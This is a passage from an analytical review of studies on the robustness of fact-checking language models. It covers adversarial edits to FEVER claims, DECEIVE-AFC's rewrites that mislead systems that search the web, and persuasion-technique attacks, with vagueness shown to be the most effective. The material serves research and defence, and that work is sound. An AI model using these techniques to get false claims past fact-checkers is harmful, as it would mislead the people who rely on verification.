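Prompted models, such as GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Aarnes and Setty tested, have less opportunity than fine-tuned ones to learn the habits of FEVER's annotators, but they aren't necessarily harder to mislead. FactEval tests prompted models on FEVER claims with small edits, mostly to spelling and grammar. DECEIVE-AFC rewrites real-world claims to mislead systems that search the web.

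### Seventeen small edits

In *FactEval*, Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) edited the claims in FEVER but left the evidence unchanged. They compared a fine-tuned BERT with three prompted models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. The prompted models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than today's. Llama was a base model, trained only to continue text, while Mistral and Gemma had also been trained to follow instructions.

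The paper's abstract mentions 16 manipulations, but its examples and results cover 17. Three of them (phonetic spellings, homoglyphs and LEET) come in two strengths, which makes 20 tests. Homoglyphs are characters that look alike, such as "n" and "ñ", and LEET replaces letters with similar-looking digits, as in "5candal" for "Scandal". The table groups the manipulations by kind and averages the published accuracies. For each prompted model, it uses the prompt with the highest accuracy on unedited claims.

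| Kind of edit | Manipulations | BERT | Mistral | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.0% | 83.8% | 77.4% | 66.6% |
| Same meaning, different form | Contractions, expansions, numbers as words, synonyms | 81.5% | 81.7% | 75.1% | 63.3% |
| Disturbed or added words | Shuffled words, repeated phrase, repeated word, wrong verb form, "and true is true" added | 79.0% | 75.4% | 72.1% | 54.0% |
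| Misspelling | Typos, phonetic spellings, letters swapped, repeated, inserted or deleted | 72.4% | 78.0% | 71.9% | 57.8% |
| Lookalike characters | Homoglyphs, LEET | 61.7% | 60.1% | 61.8% | 46.2% |
| All 20 tests | | 73.7% | 74.5% | 70.6% | 55.6% |

BERT starts 10 points ahead of Mistral but ends slightly behind it, while the other two models keep their ranks. Lookalike characters, a form of character noise, lower scores the most. Under the stronger form of LEET, every model in the table scores 51% or lower, compared with 33% for guessing.

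None of the 17 manipulations is meant to change the correct verdict, so FactEval doesn't test whether prompted models detect a negation or a false number. Some edits change the meaning by accident. In one published example, swapping characters turned "1997 was the year No Way Out was released" into a claim about 1979. Llama and Gemma answered REFUTED, which is the right verdict on the new claim, but the paper lists it as an error. Replacing adjectives also turned the film title *A Good Day to Die Hard* into "A nice Day to Die Hard".

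### How much of BERT's drop is real

Mamta and Cocarascu conclude that BERT is less robust than the instruction-tuned models, Mistral and Gemma. They base this on attack success rates, which largely match the fall in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy. For contractions and BERT:

$$\frac{94.01 - 81.36}{94.01} \approx 13.5\%$$

On accuracy under attack, however, BERT beats Gemma by 3 points on average and is almost level with Mistral.

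BERT's losses also look too large for some edits. Contracting phrases like "did not" or expanding ones like "didn't" can only affect claims that contain such phrases. Yet each edit lowers BERT's accuracy by more than 12 points, about as much as synonyms or wrong verb forms do. If the edited test sets include unchanged claims, too few claims changed to explain such a loss. If they include only changed claims, 94.01% is the wrong baseline, because BERT may have done worse on those claims before the edit.

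An adversarial fine-tuning experiment points to the same problem. Mamta and Cocarascu added edited claims to BERT's training data, which raised its accuracy on the weaker form of LEET from 51.67% to 78.96%. Its accuracy on unedited claims stayed between 93% and 94% whichever type of edit they added. But none of the resulting models scored above 79% on edited claims, even on the type of edit they had been trained on. So some of the gap between edited and unedited claims probably has a cause other than the edits.

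### Prompts

FactEval's few-shot prompts contain two worked examples of each label. Its chain-of-thought prompts have no examples and ask the model to think step by step. The next table compares each prompt type's accuracy on unedited claims with its average accuracy over the 20 tests.

| Model | Prompt | Unedited | Edited | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Zero-shot | 72.7% | 65.3% | 7.5 |
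| Mistral | Few-shot | 83.8% | 74.5% | 9.3 |
| Mistral | Chain of thought | 81.1% | 70.6% | 10.5 |
| Llama | Zero-shot | 57.4% | 43.4% | 14.0 |
| Llama | Few-shot | 66.6% | 55.6% | 11.0 |
| Gemma | Zero-shot | 77.4% | 70.6% | 6.8 |
| Gemma | Few-shot | 61.3% | 52.0% | 9.3 |
| Gemma | Chain of thought | 72.1% | 61.5% | 10.5 |

With BERT included, the nine settings rank in almost the same order on edited claims as on unedited ones (Spearman's ρ ≈ 0.97), so clean accuracy is a good guide here to accuracy under character and word noise. The agreement is less impressive than it would be for nine separate systems, because several settings share a model and the clean scores are far apart.

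Worked examples helped Mistral and Llama on both unedited and edited claims. Mistral gained 11 points on unedited claims and 9 on edited ones. Chain-of-thought prompting raised Mistral's scores by 8 and 5 points, respectively, but seems to have hurt Llama, which stayed below 48% on claims with and without dates, perhaps because it had not been trained to follow instructions.

Gemma's results are harder to interpret because the paper probably swapped two of its labels. The main results give 77.44% for zero-shot prompting and 61.25% for few-shot, but a separate breakdown by whether claims mention dates implies roughly the reverse. If the breakdown is right, few-shot prompting helped Gemma too, and chain of thought improved on its zero-shot score.

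Mamta and Cocarascu also tested whether prompting could replace adversarial fine-tuning. For each kind of edit, they gave Mistral a prompt with 12 examples, half of them edited. Accuracy on edited claims rose in six of the 20 tests, including LEET and shuffled words, and fell in the other 14. In nine tests, accuracy rose on unedited claims but fell on edited ones. For example, with contractions, the 12-example prompt raised accuracy on unedited claims from 83.82% to 87.40% but lowered it on edited claims from 81.87% to 80.71%. Choosing the prompt by its accuracy on unedited FEVER claims would therefore have made Mistral slightly less accurate on claims edited with contractions.

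### Systems that search before judging

Evaluations that supply gold evidence leave out much of what current fact-checking systems do. A search-enabled system interprets the claim, writes search queries, reads the results and produces a verdict with a written justification. The claim affects every step. In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who can change only the claim and has no access to the system's internals or sources.

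Their attacks fall into three categories. The first makes the claim harder to search for, for example by describing people or places indirectly instead of naming them. The second makes it harder to reason about by using complicated sentences or adding true but irrelevant details. The third turns a simple fact into one that takes several steps to check. All three are supposed to preserve the original facts.

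Ou and colleagues developed the rewritten claims using OpenAI's GPT-4o-search-preview, a model with web search, as a surrogate, meaning a stand-in that an attacker can query freely. They then tested the claims on three published systems: HiSS, which splits a claim into smaller ones; LEMMA, which adds search results to a model's reasoning; and DEFAME, which chooses its own tools and depth of search. The claims came from MOCHEG, a dataset of real-world claims, with 817 positive and 825 negative items. For comparison, they applied four kinds of noise from FactEval.

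| System | Original claims | Noise (range) | Rewritten claims | Drop (points) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 90.5% | – | 57.4% | 33.1 | 36.6% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 70.6–73.1% | 53.7% | 25.0 | 31.4% |
| HiSS | 77.5% | 69.1–73.4% | 61.9% | 15.6 | 19.5% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 55.2–59.7% | 51.1% | 15.0 | 18.8% |

The abstract reports a drop in accuracy from 78.7% to 53.7%, which is the result for DEFAME alone and the largest drop among the three target systems. DEFAME was the most accurate on original claims, by just over a point, but finished 8 points behind HiSS on rewritten claims. A small lead in accuracy on original claims was again a poor predictor of robustness. LEMMA came last on both sets of claims, and its 51.1% is about what guessing between two labels would give.

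Noise lowered these systems' accuracy less than the rewritten claims did. LEET lowered DEFAME's accuracy by 8 points, compared with 32 to 41 points for few-shot Mistral in FactEval. Web search may have helped DEFAME, since search engines often correct spelling, but the gap could also come from the different models and claims in the two studies. HiSS refused to judge so many of the LEET claims that Ou and colleagues left out its result.

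The attack success rate of the rewritten claims is about half as high on HiSS and LEMMA as on the surrogate, and 86% as high on DEFAME. Ou and colleagues don't say which language models the three systems use. If DEFAME's model is closely related to the surrogate, the high rate on DEFAME is weaker evidence that the attack transfers to unfamiliar systems.

### True claims that look false

According to the published precision and recall, the attack reduced the surrogate's accuracy from 85.4% to 40.1% on the 817 positive claims and from about 96% to about 75% on the negative ones. If "positive" means true, which seems likely, the attack was better at making true claims look false than at getting false claims accepted.

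One possible reason is that the surrogate treats a lack of supporting evidence as a sign that a claim is false, so it would often judge claims false when they are harder to search for. LEMMA erred in the opposite direction, giving a positive verdict on about 78% of the claims in the attacked set, compared with about 33% for the surrogate. An attacker who wanted to spread a falsehood would therefore do much better against LEMMA. Overall accuracy does not show this difference.

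### The stage that fails

Ou and colleagues attribute the successful attacks mainly to changes in the justification and in how the system reasons about evidence. To support this, they compare the justifications for original and rewritten claims using ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words. The similarity is 0.470 after a successful attack and 0.617 after a failed one.

This comparison can't show whether the search or the reasoning failed. A system that changes its verdict has to justify the new one, so its explanation will change whether it found the wrong pages or misread the right ones. Success rates for each category of attack would give some indication, but the paper doesn't report them. A more direct test would give the verdict model the rewritten claim with the evidence found for the original. If accuracy recovered, the errors would have come from the search.

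The surrogate's high starting accuracy gives some reason to suspect that the search causes the drop. According to Ou and colleagues, the surrogate can often find published fact-checks that contain the original claim and its verdict. A rewritten claim may no longer lead to those fact-checks, so the system would have to verify the claim from other sources. Its accuracy could then fall sharply even if its reasoning were as good as before.

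The paper suggests two defences but tests neither. One is fine-tuning on pairs of original and rewritten claims, and the other is checking search queries and sources before the verdict.

### Checks on the rewritten claims

So that the original verdicts would still apply to the rewritten claims, Ou and colleagues required a similarity score of at least 0.85 between the two versions and used a natural language inference model to check that each followed from the other.

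For the final evaluation, the researchers lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7 and required only that the two claims not contradict each other, the same weak condition as in AdvERSEM's prompt. People checked that the facts were unchanged in claims that passed only the weaker test. The paper does not report how often these checkers agreed.

In one experiment, removing the automatic meaning check reduced the share of attacks that counted as valid successes. With the check, 42.1% of attacks changed the surrogate's verdict and 36.6% counted as valid successes. Without it, 43.3% changed the verdict but only 23.1% were valid, because nearly half of the claims that changed the verdict failed the final evaluation.

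The reported accuracies may also understate the effect of the rewrites. A rewritten claim replaced its original in the test set only if it passed the checks, so some claims in the "attacked" set may be unaltered.

### Ordinary rewriting

The attacks in DECEIVE-AFC repeatedly search for wording that makes fact-checkers fail, but most rewriting has no such purpose. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked language models to polish scientific claims, for instance by correcting their grammar or making them more cautious. They then tested whether 11 open-weight models that read images and text, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL, could judge if a table or figure from a paper supported each claim.

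Most models showed no significant loss of accuracy on rewritten claims. Gemma 4 31B had the highest F1 score on the original claims, 0.824, and scored between 0.798 and 0.822 on the rewritten ones. It also scored highest on every kind of rewriting except cautious wording, where Qwen3-VL-32B scored 0.002 higher.

Cautious wording did affect how often the models judged a claim supported. For Gemma 4 31B, this share rose by 7.8 percentage points on claims that the evidence refutes, compared with 1.9 on claims that it supports. All 11 models became more willing to accept refuted claims. This isn't always a mistake, since "about 46.6%" is easier to satisfy than "46.6%", and human judges found that some rewrites had changed the meaning. Still, vagueness may be a more promising way to get a false claim accepted than a change of style alone. (Rewriting with persuasion techniques, the subject of *LLM-Based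 Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026), changes style for a more deliberate purpose.)

### Reversed claims and false premises in newer models

*Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 400 claims from FEVEROUS and HOVER, a dataset of claims that require several pieces of evidence. Most of the models were released in 2025, and they included OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All 16 judged 85 of the claims correctly. When another model, o4-mini, reversed the meaning of those 85, the 16 models' average accuracy on them fell from 100% to 68%.

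Part of the 32-point fall probably comes from how Lin and colleagues chose the claims. They selected only claims that every model got right, so accuracy started at 100%. Some of those verdicts were probably lucky, and the models would score lower even on new claims of equal difficulty. The models averaged about 56% across the whole study, so the reversed claims, at 68%, were still easier than the typical claim. A fairer test would also reverse claims that some models had misjudged, and would have people check the new labels.

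False information in a question can mislead more recent models too. In February 2026, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots with web search on multiple-choice questions about the day's news. The researchers then wrote questions with a false detail, such as a statistic credited to the wrong organisation. This task is related to fact verification, but the chatbot has to notice the false detail without being asked to check it.

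| Model | Accuracy with false premise | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

On ordinary questions, the same four models scored between 88% and 96%. Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro tied for first and GPT-5 came last, which broadly matches their ranking under manipulation. But the gap between the best and worst models grew from 8 points on ordinary questions to 51 under manipulation. Accuracy on ordinary questions therefore roughly predicted the models' order, but was almost no help in predicting the size of the differences between them.

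The scores also depend on what counts as a correct answer. In the published examples, the correct choice is "Insufficient information to answer", and no option lets the model reject the premise. Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78% of the false details but chose a correct answer on only 46% of the questions. Some of its errors may therefore have occurred because the right option was unclear, even though it had detected the false detail. Each model answered only 100 of these questions, so the smaller gaps are uncertain.

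Web search can help a model recover from a false premise. Grok 4 detected fewer false premises than Gemini or Claude, but often found the correct information through search anyway. On ordinary questions, however, over 70% of mistakes were search errors, in which the model failed to find a relevant source or relied on one with different details.

### FEVER in the pretraining data

A prompted model may have seen FEVER in training even if nobody fine-tuned it on the dataset, because FEVER's claims and labels have been on the web for years and language models are trained on web pages. Researchers call the presence of test material in training data "contamination". *WinoWhat* (2025) describes degrees of it, from information about a task to the test items with their labels.

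The mildest kind of contamination is almost certain for FEVER, because its evidence comes from Wikipedia, a standard part of pretraining data. Models may also have seen the labelled claims, but none of these studies measures this. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) cites the discovery that C4, a web collection used to train several models, contained test items from several other benchmarks, copied from GitHub. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) found signs that even LLaMA-7B had memorised passages from reading-comprehension tests, though it did not examine the questions or answers. A search for exact copies of test items can miss reworded ones, and developers often keep their training data secret.

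Contamination could make a model look better on FactEval's label-preserving edits and worse on reversed claims like those of Lin and colleagues, who suggest leaked test data as one explanation for some of their results. Suppose a model has memorised FEVER's REFUTED label for the *Bullitt* claim. If it applies that label to a reworded version, it will be correct and appear robust, but the same label will be wrong if the claim has been negated.

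With evidence supplied but no examples, Llama scored 57% on FEVER and Mistral 73%. These scores don't suggest that either model remembered many labels, though newer and larger models may remember more. Suzgun and colleagues avoided the problem by taking their questions from news published after the models' training data ended, so memorised test items can't explain why those models did so much worse when a question contained a false detail.

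## Claims rewritten with persuasion techniques

People who spread disinformation often rely on slogans, appeals to patriotism and vague wording, and a language model can add these to any claim automatically. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, tested whether such rewriting misleads fact verifiers. They trained the verifiers only on unmodified FEVER or FEVEROUS claims, so the results show how well benchmark accuracy carries over to persuasive claims. On FEVER, three verifiers' scores differed by up to 4 points on the original claims, but all three scored about 76% on the persuasive versions.

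### Fifteen techniques and two attackers

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, rewrote the claims. The researchers started with 23 persuasion techniques and checked 30 rewrites of each by hand. They kept a technique only if more than 80% of its rewrites had the same correct verdict as the original claims, which left 15:

| Type | Techniques kept | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative wording | Vagueness, repetition, loaded language | Blurs, repeats or colours parts of it |
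| Justification | Appeals to patriotism, authority, popularity and values | Presents it as something others endorse |
| Call | Slogans, phrases that shut down discussion | Makes it catchy or discourages questions |
| Attack on reputation | Insults, guilt by association, doubt, charges of hypocrisy | Discredits someone |
| Distraction | Red herrings, "whataboutism" | Brings up something else |

One false FEVER claim is that "One Dance" was Drake's first number one single in 34 countries. According to the evidence, the song reached number one in 15. The rewrite that appeals to popularity begins "Everyone is celebrating One Dance" and keeps the figure of 34. The verifier rejected the original claim and accepted the rewrite.

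The study has two attackers. A random attacker picks one of the 15 techniques without knowing the verifier's weaknesses, so its result is an average over all the rewrites. A worst-case attacker tries all 15 versions of a claim on the verifier and keeps the one that pushes it furthest toward the wrong verdict.

For comparison, Leite and colleagues also applied six ordinary rewrites. They used Qwen to write two of them, the neutral paraphrases and the informal versions, so any extra damage from persuasion isn't simply the effect of rewriting claims with a language model.

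### Three verifiers with almost the same score

The verifiers are RoBERTa-base, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each fine-tuned to choose between True and False. The researchers left out NOT ENOUGH INFO claims. This table gives accuracy on FEVER with gold evidence:

| Claims | RoBERTa | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3% | 90.3% | 91.4% |
| Synonyms | 84.5% | 81.5% | 83.3% |
| Typing errors | 86.9% | 84.7% | 87.9% |
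| Swapped words | 92.9% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| Translated to German and back | 92.2% | 87.9% | 89.1% |
| Informal style | 90.1% | 87.3% | 89.0% |
| Neutral paraphrase | 91.2% | 86.7% | 87.6% |
| Persuasion, random | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.0% |
| Persuasion, worst case | 16.4% | 12.7% | 15.0% |

The ordinary rewrites lower scores by at most about 10 points and mostly preserve the verifiers' ranking. RoBERTa leads Llama by 4.0 points on the original claims and by an average of 3.8 on the six ordinary rewrites, but by only 0.3 under random persuasion. Someone who chose RoBERTa over Llama for its FEVER score would gain some robustness to paraphrases and swapped words but almost none to persuasion.

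On FEVEROUS, RoBERTa has the highest accuracy on the original claims (89.4%, against 85.0% for Llama and 88.6% for Mistral) but the lowest under random persuasion (72.6%, against 76.5% for both Llama and Mistral). Three verifiers are too few to establish a general relationship, but a lead of a few points on the original claims may not persist after this kind of rewriting.

The losses are also large compared with how much evidence improves accuracy. A RoBERTa model trained without any evidence judged 81.4% of the original FEVER claims correctly, 5 percentage points more than RoBERTa scored on persuasive claims when given the correct evidence.

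Longer claims don't explain the drop. Persuasive rewriting added about 1.4 tokens on average, and red herrings, which added the most, almost never got a false claim accepted when the verifier had gold evidence. The result also doesn't seem specific to Qwen. When Llama 3 wrote the persuasive FEVEROUS claims instead, RoBERTa's accuracy was 72.7%, almost the same as with Qwen's claims.

### False claims accepted and true claims rejected

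Overall accuracy hides a large difference between two kinds of error. The next table gives attack success rates for RoBERTa under random persuasion:

| Error | FEVER, no evidence | FEVER, gold evidence | FEVEROUS, no evidence | FEVEROUS, gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim accepted | 30.6% | 7.0% | 31.8% | 3.9% |
| True claim rejected | 21.7% | 39.2% | 29.9% | 44.9% |

Gold evidence protects RoBERTa well against accepting false claims but makes it reject more true ones. On FEVER, which has equal numbers of true and false test claims, roughly 85% of the new errors are rejected true claims.

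The difference makes sense because a verifier needs only one conflict with the evidence to reject a claim, but needs support for the whole sentence to accept one. In the Drake claim, the conflict between 34 and 15 countries remains after the rewrite. If a true claim about a song now begins "Everyone is celebrating", the evidence covers the song but not the celebrating. FEVER training rewards a model for accepting only what the evidence supports, and these verifiers had no NOT ENOUGH INFO label, so they could withhold support only by labelling the claim false.

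Systems that do have a third label seem to use it in such cases. Usmanova and colleagues report that the two leading AVeriTeC systems they tested often answered NOT ENOUGH INFO when a claim informally paraphrased a scientific finding.

Some of the rejections are therefore debatable. The annotators who checked the persuasive claims had to find the core fact and judge only that, whereas RoBERTa had no instruction to ignore rhetoric. But Llama and Mistral were instructed to focus on the core fact and still lost 14 and 15 points on FEVER, so a different interpretation of the task is probably not the whole explanation.

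A randomly chosen persuasion technique does little to help someone get a false claim past a verifier that has good evidence. The true claims that the verifier rejects matter more in everyday use. Honest people also write slogans and appeal to shared values, so a verifier like this one would reject many of their true claims even when nobody is trying to fool it.

Without evidence, a verifier can rely only on the claim's wording and what it learned in training. In this setting, slogans and vague wording mislead verifiers most often on FEVER, where they accept 74% of false claims rewritten as slogans and 73% of those rewritten in vague terms. Leite and colleagues suggest that slogans resemble headlines and so seem credible. A simpler possibility is that rewriting removes the negations and other phrases that mark refuted claims in FEVER.

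Style also affects accuracy on whole articles. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) tested whether three small language models could tell real news articles from fake ones without evidence or fine-tuning. Sensational or emotional rewriting cut accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original level, but the models remained just as confident. Neutral rewriting did much less harm. The study could not rule out that sensational text would make the same models worse at any task.

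### Why vagueness does the most damage

The techniques differ greatly in how often they get a false claim accepted:

| Technique | FEVER, no evidence | FEVER, gold evidence | FEVEROUS, gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 73% | 38% | 15% |
| Repetition | 33% | 25% | 10% |
| Appeal to values | 62% | 11% | 4% |
| Appeal to patriotism | 51% | 10% | 6% |
| Slogan | 74% | 7% | 18% |
| Appeal to authority | 35% | 7% | 4% |
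| Appeal to popularity | 30% | 5% | 6% |
| The other eight | 3–31% | 1–4% | 1–3% |

(With gold evidence, the rates for all 15 techniques average about 8% on FEVER and 5% on FEVEROUS, slightly above the 7.0% and 3.9% published for the random attacker. The paper doesn't explain the difference.)

Most techniques add something to a false claim and leave the false detail in place, but vagueness weakens the detail itself. For example, the evidence refutes the claim that the ending of *Hannah and Her Sisters* is unrelated to Thanksgiving, since the film ends with a Thanksgiving dinner. In the vague version, the ending has "a nuanced disconnect from the holiday season", and it is hard to say what evidence would refute that.

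People have trouble with such claims too. In *AmbiFC* (2021), a dataset of ambiguous claims, several annotators judged each claim against sections of Wikipedia pages. They agreed fully on 63,201 judgements. On 31,144 others, they were split between a neutral verdict and either support or refutation, and on only 6,248 did some choose support and others refutation. Disagreement over an ambiguous claim is thus usually about whether the evidence settles it, but the verifiers in the persuasion study could not give a neutral verdict.

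Even slight vagueness makes newer models more likely to accept refuted claims. In tests by Wu and colleagues, cautious rewriting raised acceptance of these claims by 2.4 to 9.0 percentage points, depending on the model. Inserting a single cautious word such as "approximately" raised it by 1.4 to 3.7 points.

Repetition is less effective than vagueness but shows a fault in the verifier more clearly. One rewrite took a false claim that the *Hunger Games* series has three films and named the series three times before giving the same number. The evidence gives the number as four, which contradicts both versions equally. In the hand check, the correct verdict stayed the same for 29 of 30 repetitive rewrites, yet the verifier accepted a quarter of false FEVER claims rewritten this way.

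Leite and colleagues suggest that richer evidence limits the damage, because vagueness succeeded much less often on FEVEROUS, where each claim has more evidence and some of it comes from tables. But FEVEROUS claims are also about three times as long, so a vague rewrite may leave other false details intact. Slogans succeeded more often on FEVEROUS (18%) than on FEVER (7%). They were nine tokens shorter than the original claims on average, and shortening a long claim that much must often remove some of its facts, perhaps including the false one.

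### The same model without fine-tuning

An appendix to the study isolates the effect of clean fine-tuning by comparing the fine-tuned Llama 3 with the same model given only an instruction. All scores are with gold evidence:

| Dataset | Fine-tuning | Original claims | Random persuasion | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | No | 89.3% | 77.1% | 15.3% |
| FEVER | Yes | 90.3% | 76.1% | 12.7% |
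| FEVEROUS | No | 78.2% | 69.1% | 14.6% |
| FEVEROUS | Yes | 85.0% | 76.5% | 35.4% |

The researchers conclude that the weakness isn't an artefact of fine-tuning, and the untrained model's losses of 12 and 9 points support this. The table also shows that transfer results differ between the two datasets. On FEVER, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 1 point on the original claims and lowered it by 1 point under random persuasion. On FEVEROUS, it raised both scores by about 7 points and the worst-case score by 21.

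So clean fine-tuning can improve robustness to persuasion, at least when the model has much to learn from the dataset. In Aarnes and Setty's experiment with altered numbers, by contrast, clean fine-tuning destroyed most of Qwen3-8B's existing robustness. One likely reason for the difference is that most persuasive rewrites preserve the verdict, so a model that is better at judging the original claim is also more likely to judge the rewrite correctly. When an altered number reverses the verdict, a firm judgement of the original makes the model more likely to be wrong.

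The comparison covers one model from 2024, and the paper doesn't report separately how often the untrained version accepted false claims and how often it rejected true ones. The gain on FEVEROUS may come partly from the model learning how that dataset is labeled.

### Losing the evidence

Persuasive rewriting also makes evidence harder to find. Leite and colleagues tested two search methods on Wikipedia: BM25, which ranks pages by the words they share with the claim, and Contriever, a neural network that compares meanings. Random persuasion reduced the share of needed evidence found in BM25's top five pages by 17 percentage points on FEVER and 16 on FEVEROUS. For Contriever, the share fell by 8 and 12 points.

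Vagueness was again the most damaging technique. BM25 lost 53 points on FEVER and 56 on FEVEROUS, and Contriever lost 42 and 45. For example, a claim that the Malaysian plover's eggs incubate for 50 days became a claim that "the species" incubates its eggs for about one and a half months. Without the bird's name, a search has almost nothing specific to match. Repetition often fooled the verifier but hardly affected Contriever, because the added words were mostly in the claim already.

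Researchers had found a similar weakness with conversational wording five years earlier. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Robust are Fact Checking Systems on Colloquial Claims?*, used a language model trained on conversations to rewrite FEVER claims. "Kung Fu Panda was released in theaters in 2006" became "Have you watched Kung Fu Panda? It came out in 2006." Automatic filters discarded about 94% of the candidates, mostly because they left out names or changed the meaning. The results below are for the better of two verifiers:

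| Measure | FEVER | Colloquial claims |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant pages found, word matching | 90.0% | 72.2% |
| Relevant pages found, Dense Passage Retrieval | 84.0% | 79.6% |
| Label accuracy, gold evidence | 77.5% | 67.7% |
| Label accuracy, word matching | 73.8% | 60.9% |
| Label accuracy, Dense Passage Retrieval | 61.1% | 61.0% |

Filler words misled retrieval by word matching, which returned pages about the band Yes and the novel *There There*. They had little effect on Dense Passage Retrieval. The system with word matching led the one with Dense Passage Retrieval by almost 13 points on FEVER but had no lead on colloquial claims. This is another case in which choosing by benchmark accuracy would have favoured a system with no advantage on rewritten claims. With the weaker verifier, word matching kept a 2-point lead on colloquial claims.

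Kim and colleagues fine-tuned each system on the same kind of claim they tested it on, so scores on colloquial claims were lower even after training on such claims. Label errors may have contributed to the lower scores. In a human check, the assigned label fitted 82% of the filtered claims, compared with 96% of FEVER's. The researchers corrected the true and false test claims by hand, but not the training claims. They didn't test a system trained only on formal claims, so it's unclear how much the colloquial training helped.

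A system could instead turn an informal claim back into a formal one before searching. This can make evidence easier to find, but *BiCon-Gate* (2026) warns that a wrong guess about what a pronoun refers to can change the claim, so the verifier judges the wrong sentence.

### The best of 15 attempts

The worst-case attacker reduces accuracy on FEVER to between 12.7% and 16.4%, even with gold evidence. The attacker chooses from 15 rewrites of each claim, and a single faulty one can produce an apparent success, so the low accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that almost every claim has a persuasive version that misleads the verifier.

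Among the 450 rewrites that people checked for the 15 techniques, 406 kept the original verdict. The evidence no longer settled 37 others, and 7 had the opposite verdict. About 10% were therefore faulty. If every rewrite has a 10% chance of being faulty, independently of the others, the chance that a claim has at least one faulty rewrite is:

$$1-(1-0.10)^{15} = 1-0.206 \approx 79\%$$

Faults probably cluster in certain claims rather than occurring independently, because a claim that is hard to rewrite once is probably hard to rewrite 15 times. If they clustered completely, only 10% of claims would have any faults. The real share is probably between 10% and 79%.

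The 10% is also uncertain. The paper reports no measure of agreement between annotators, and the researchers chose the techniques and estimated their reliability on the same sample, which tends to make the estimate too favourable. Wu and colleagues had four researchers judge 282 of their own rewrites. The four considered 81.8% consistent with the original but often disagreed about which ones weren't.

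FEVER's original labels can be wrong too. In one published example of a successful attack, the original claim is that *Honeymoon* is Lana Del Rey's third major-label record, which the dataset labels false. But the evidence printed beside it describes the album as her "third major-label record", so the verifier was right to accept the version rewritten to appeal to patriotism.

Because of how the attacker selects rewrites, the share of faulty ones among those selected could be much higher than 10%. If a rewrite accidentally makes a false claim true, a good verifier will give True a high probability, and the attacker will choose that rewrite because True still counts as the wrong answer.

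To see what this does to the scale, imagine a verifier that never makes a mistake and answers False whenever the evidence doesn't settle a claim. On false claims, it would lose only when a rewrite reversed the verdict. On true claims, any faulty rewrite would count against it. With the published rates, independent faults and equal numbers of true and false claims, its worst-case accuracy would be:

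$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.9844^{15}+0.9022^{15}\right) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(0.79+0.21) = 50\%$$

The tested verifiers still score far below 50%, so faulty rewrites don't explain the whole drop in accuracy. Faulty rewrites matter most for true claims, where the worst-case attacker succeeded against RoBERTa 100% of the time and this flawless verifier would also fail on 79%. On false claims, the flawless verifier would fail on only 21%, compared with RoBERTa's 75.9%. Some of that gap may still come from rewrites that the evidence can no longer confirm or refute. A stricter check would test whether a rewrite is still false for the same reason as the original, as *AtomEval* (2026) does.

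The worst-case result also lacks a fair comparison, because it allows 15 attempts per claim, while each ordinary rewrite gets only one. RoBERTa classified 91.2% of neutral paraphrases correctly. If it had been tested on 15 paraphrases of every claim and its errors were independent, it would have classified all 15 correctly for only 0.912¹⁵ ≈ 25% of claims. Errors cluster in practice, so the real figure would be higher, but some of the drop comes from allowing 15 attempts.

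The random attacker's results are much more reliable. If 9.8% of the persuasive rewrites were faulty and the verifiers lost credit on all of them, that would explain at most 9.8 of the 14 to 18 points lost on FEVER, leaving at least 4 to 8. However, the verifiers lost at least as many points on the synonym claims, and Leite and colleagues didn't check how many of those were faulty. Persuasion is clearly harmful, but the table makes the difference between it and ordinary rewriting look more certain than it is.

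### Training against persuasion

Leite and colleagues did not train any verifier on persuasive claims. They left defences to later work and noted that such training might not restore robustness. No later study seems to have tried it with fact verifiers.

The closest evidence comes from question answering. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) trained adapters, which are small additions to language models, to help the models keep the right answer when a text argues for a wrong one. Each test used a family of persuasive appeals that had been left out of training. Across 12 combinations of model and family, accuracy on these unseen appeals rose by 8.5 to 45.2 points. The training also had some unwanted side effects, as the adapted models kept only 89.3% to 97.9% of their decisions on questions without persuasion.

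Verifiers might learn to ignore patriotic or popular appeals in the same way if the training data included persuasive versions of both true and false claims. If only the false claims were persuasive, a model could learn to treat rhetoric as a sign of falsehood and misjudge even more true claims. Ignoring rhetoric wouldn't help with vague claims, because the verifier still couldn't recover the missing detail. It would probably need the NOT ENOUGH INFO label for these claims, which this experiment removed.

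## Whether a rewritten claim still says the same thing: AtomEval

A verifier that changes its verdict after a rewrite has made a mistake only if the correct verdict stayed the same. *AtomEval* illustrates this with the false FEVER claim that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010, when the evidence dates it to 2007. Researchers had Mistral-7B rewrite the claim to mislead a verifier, and the model changed the year to 2007. A verifier that accepts the new date agrees with the evidence, but the usual attack success rate counts its verdict as an error.

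Unlike potency and resilience, which discount a whole attack, AtomEval checks each rewrite automatically, by testing whether it still makes the original false statement.

### Splitting a claim into atoms

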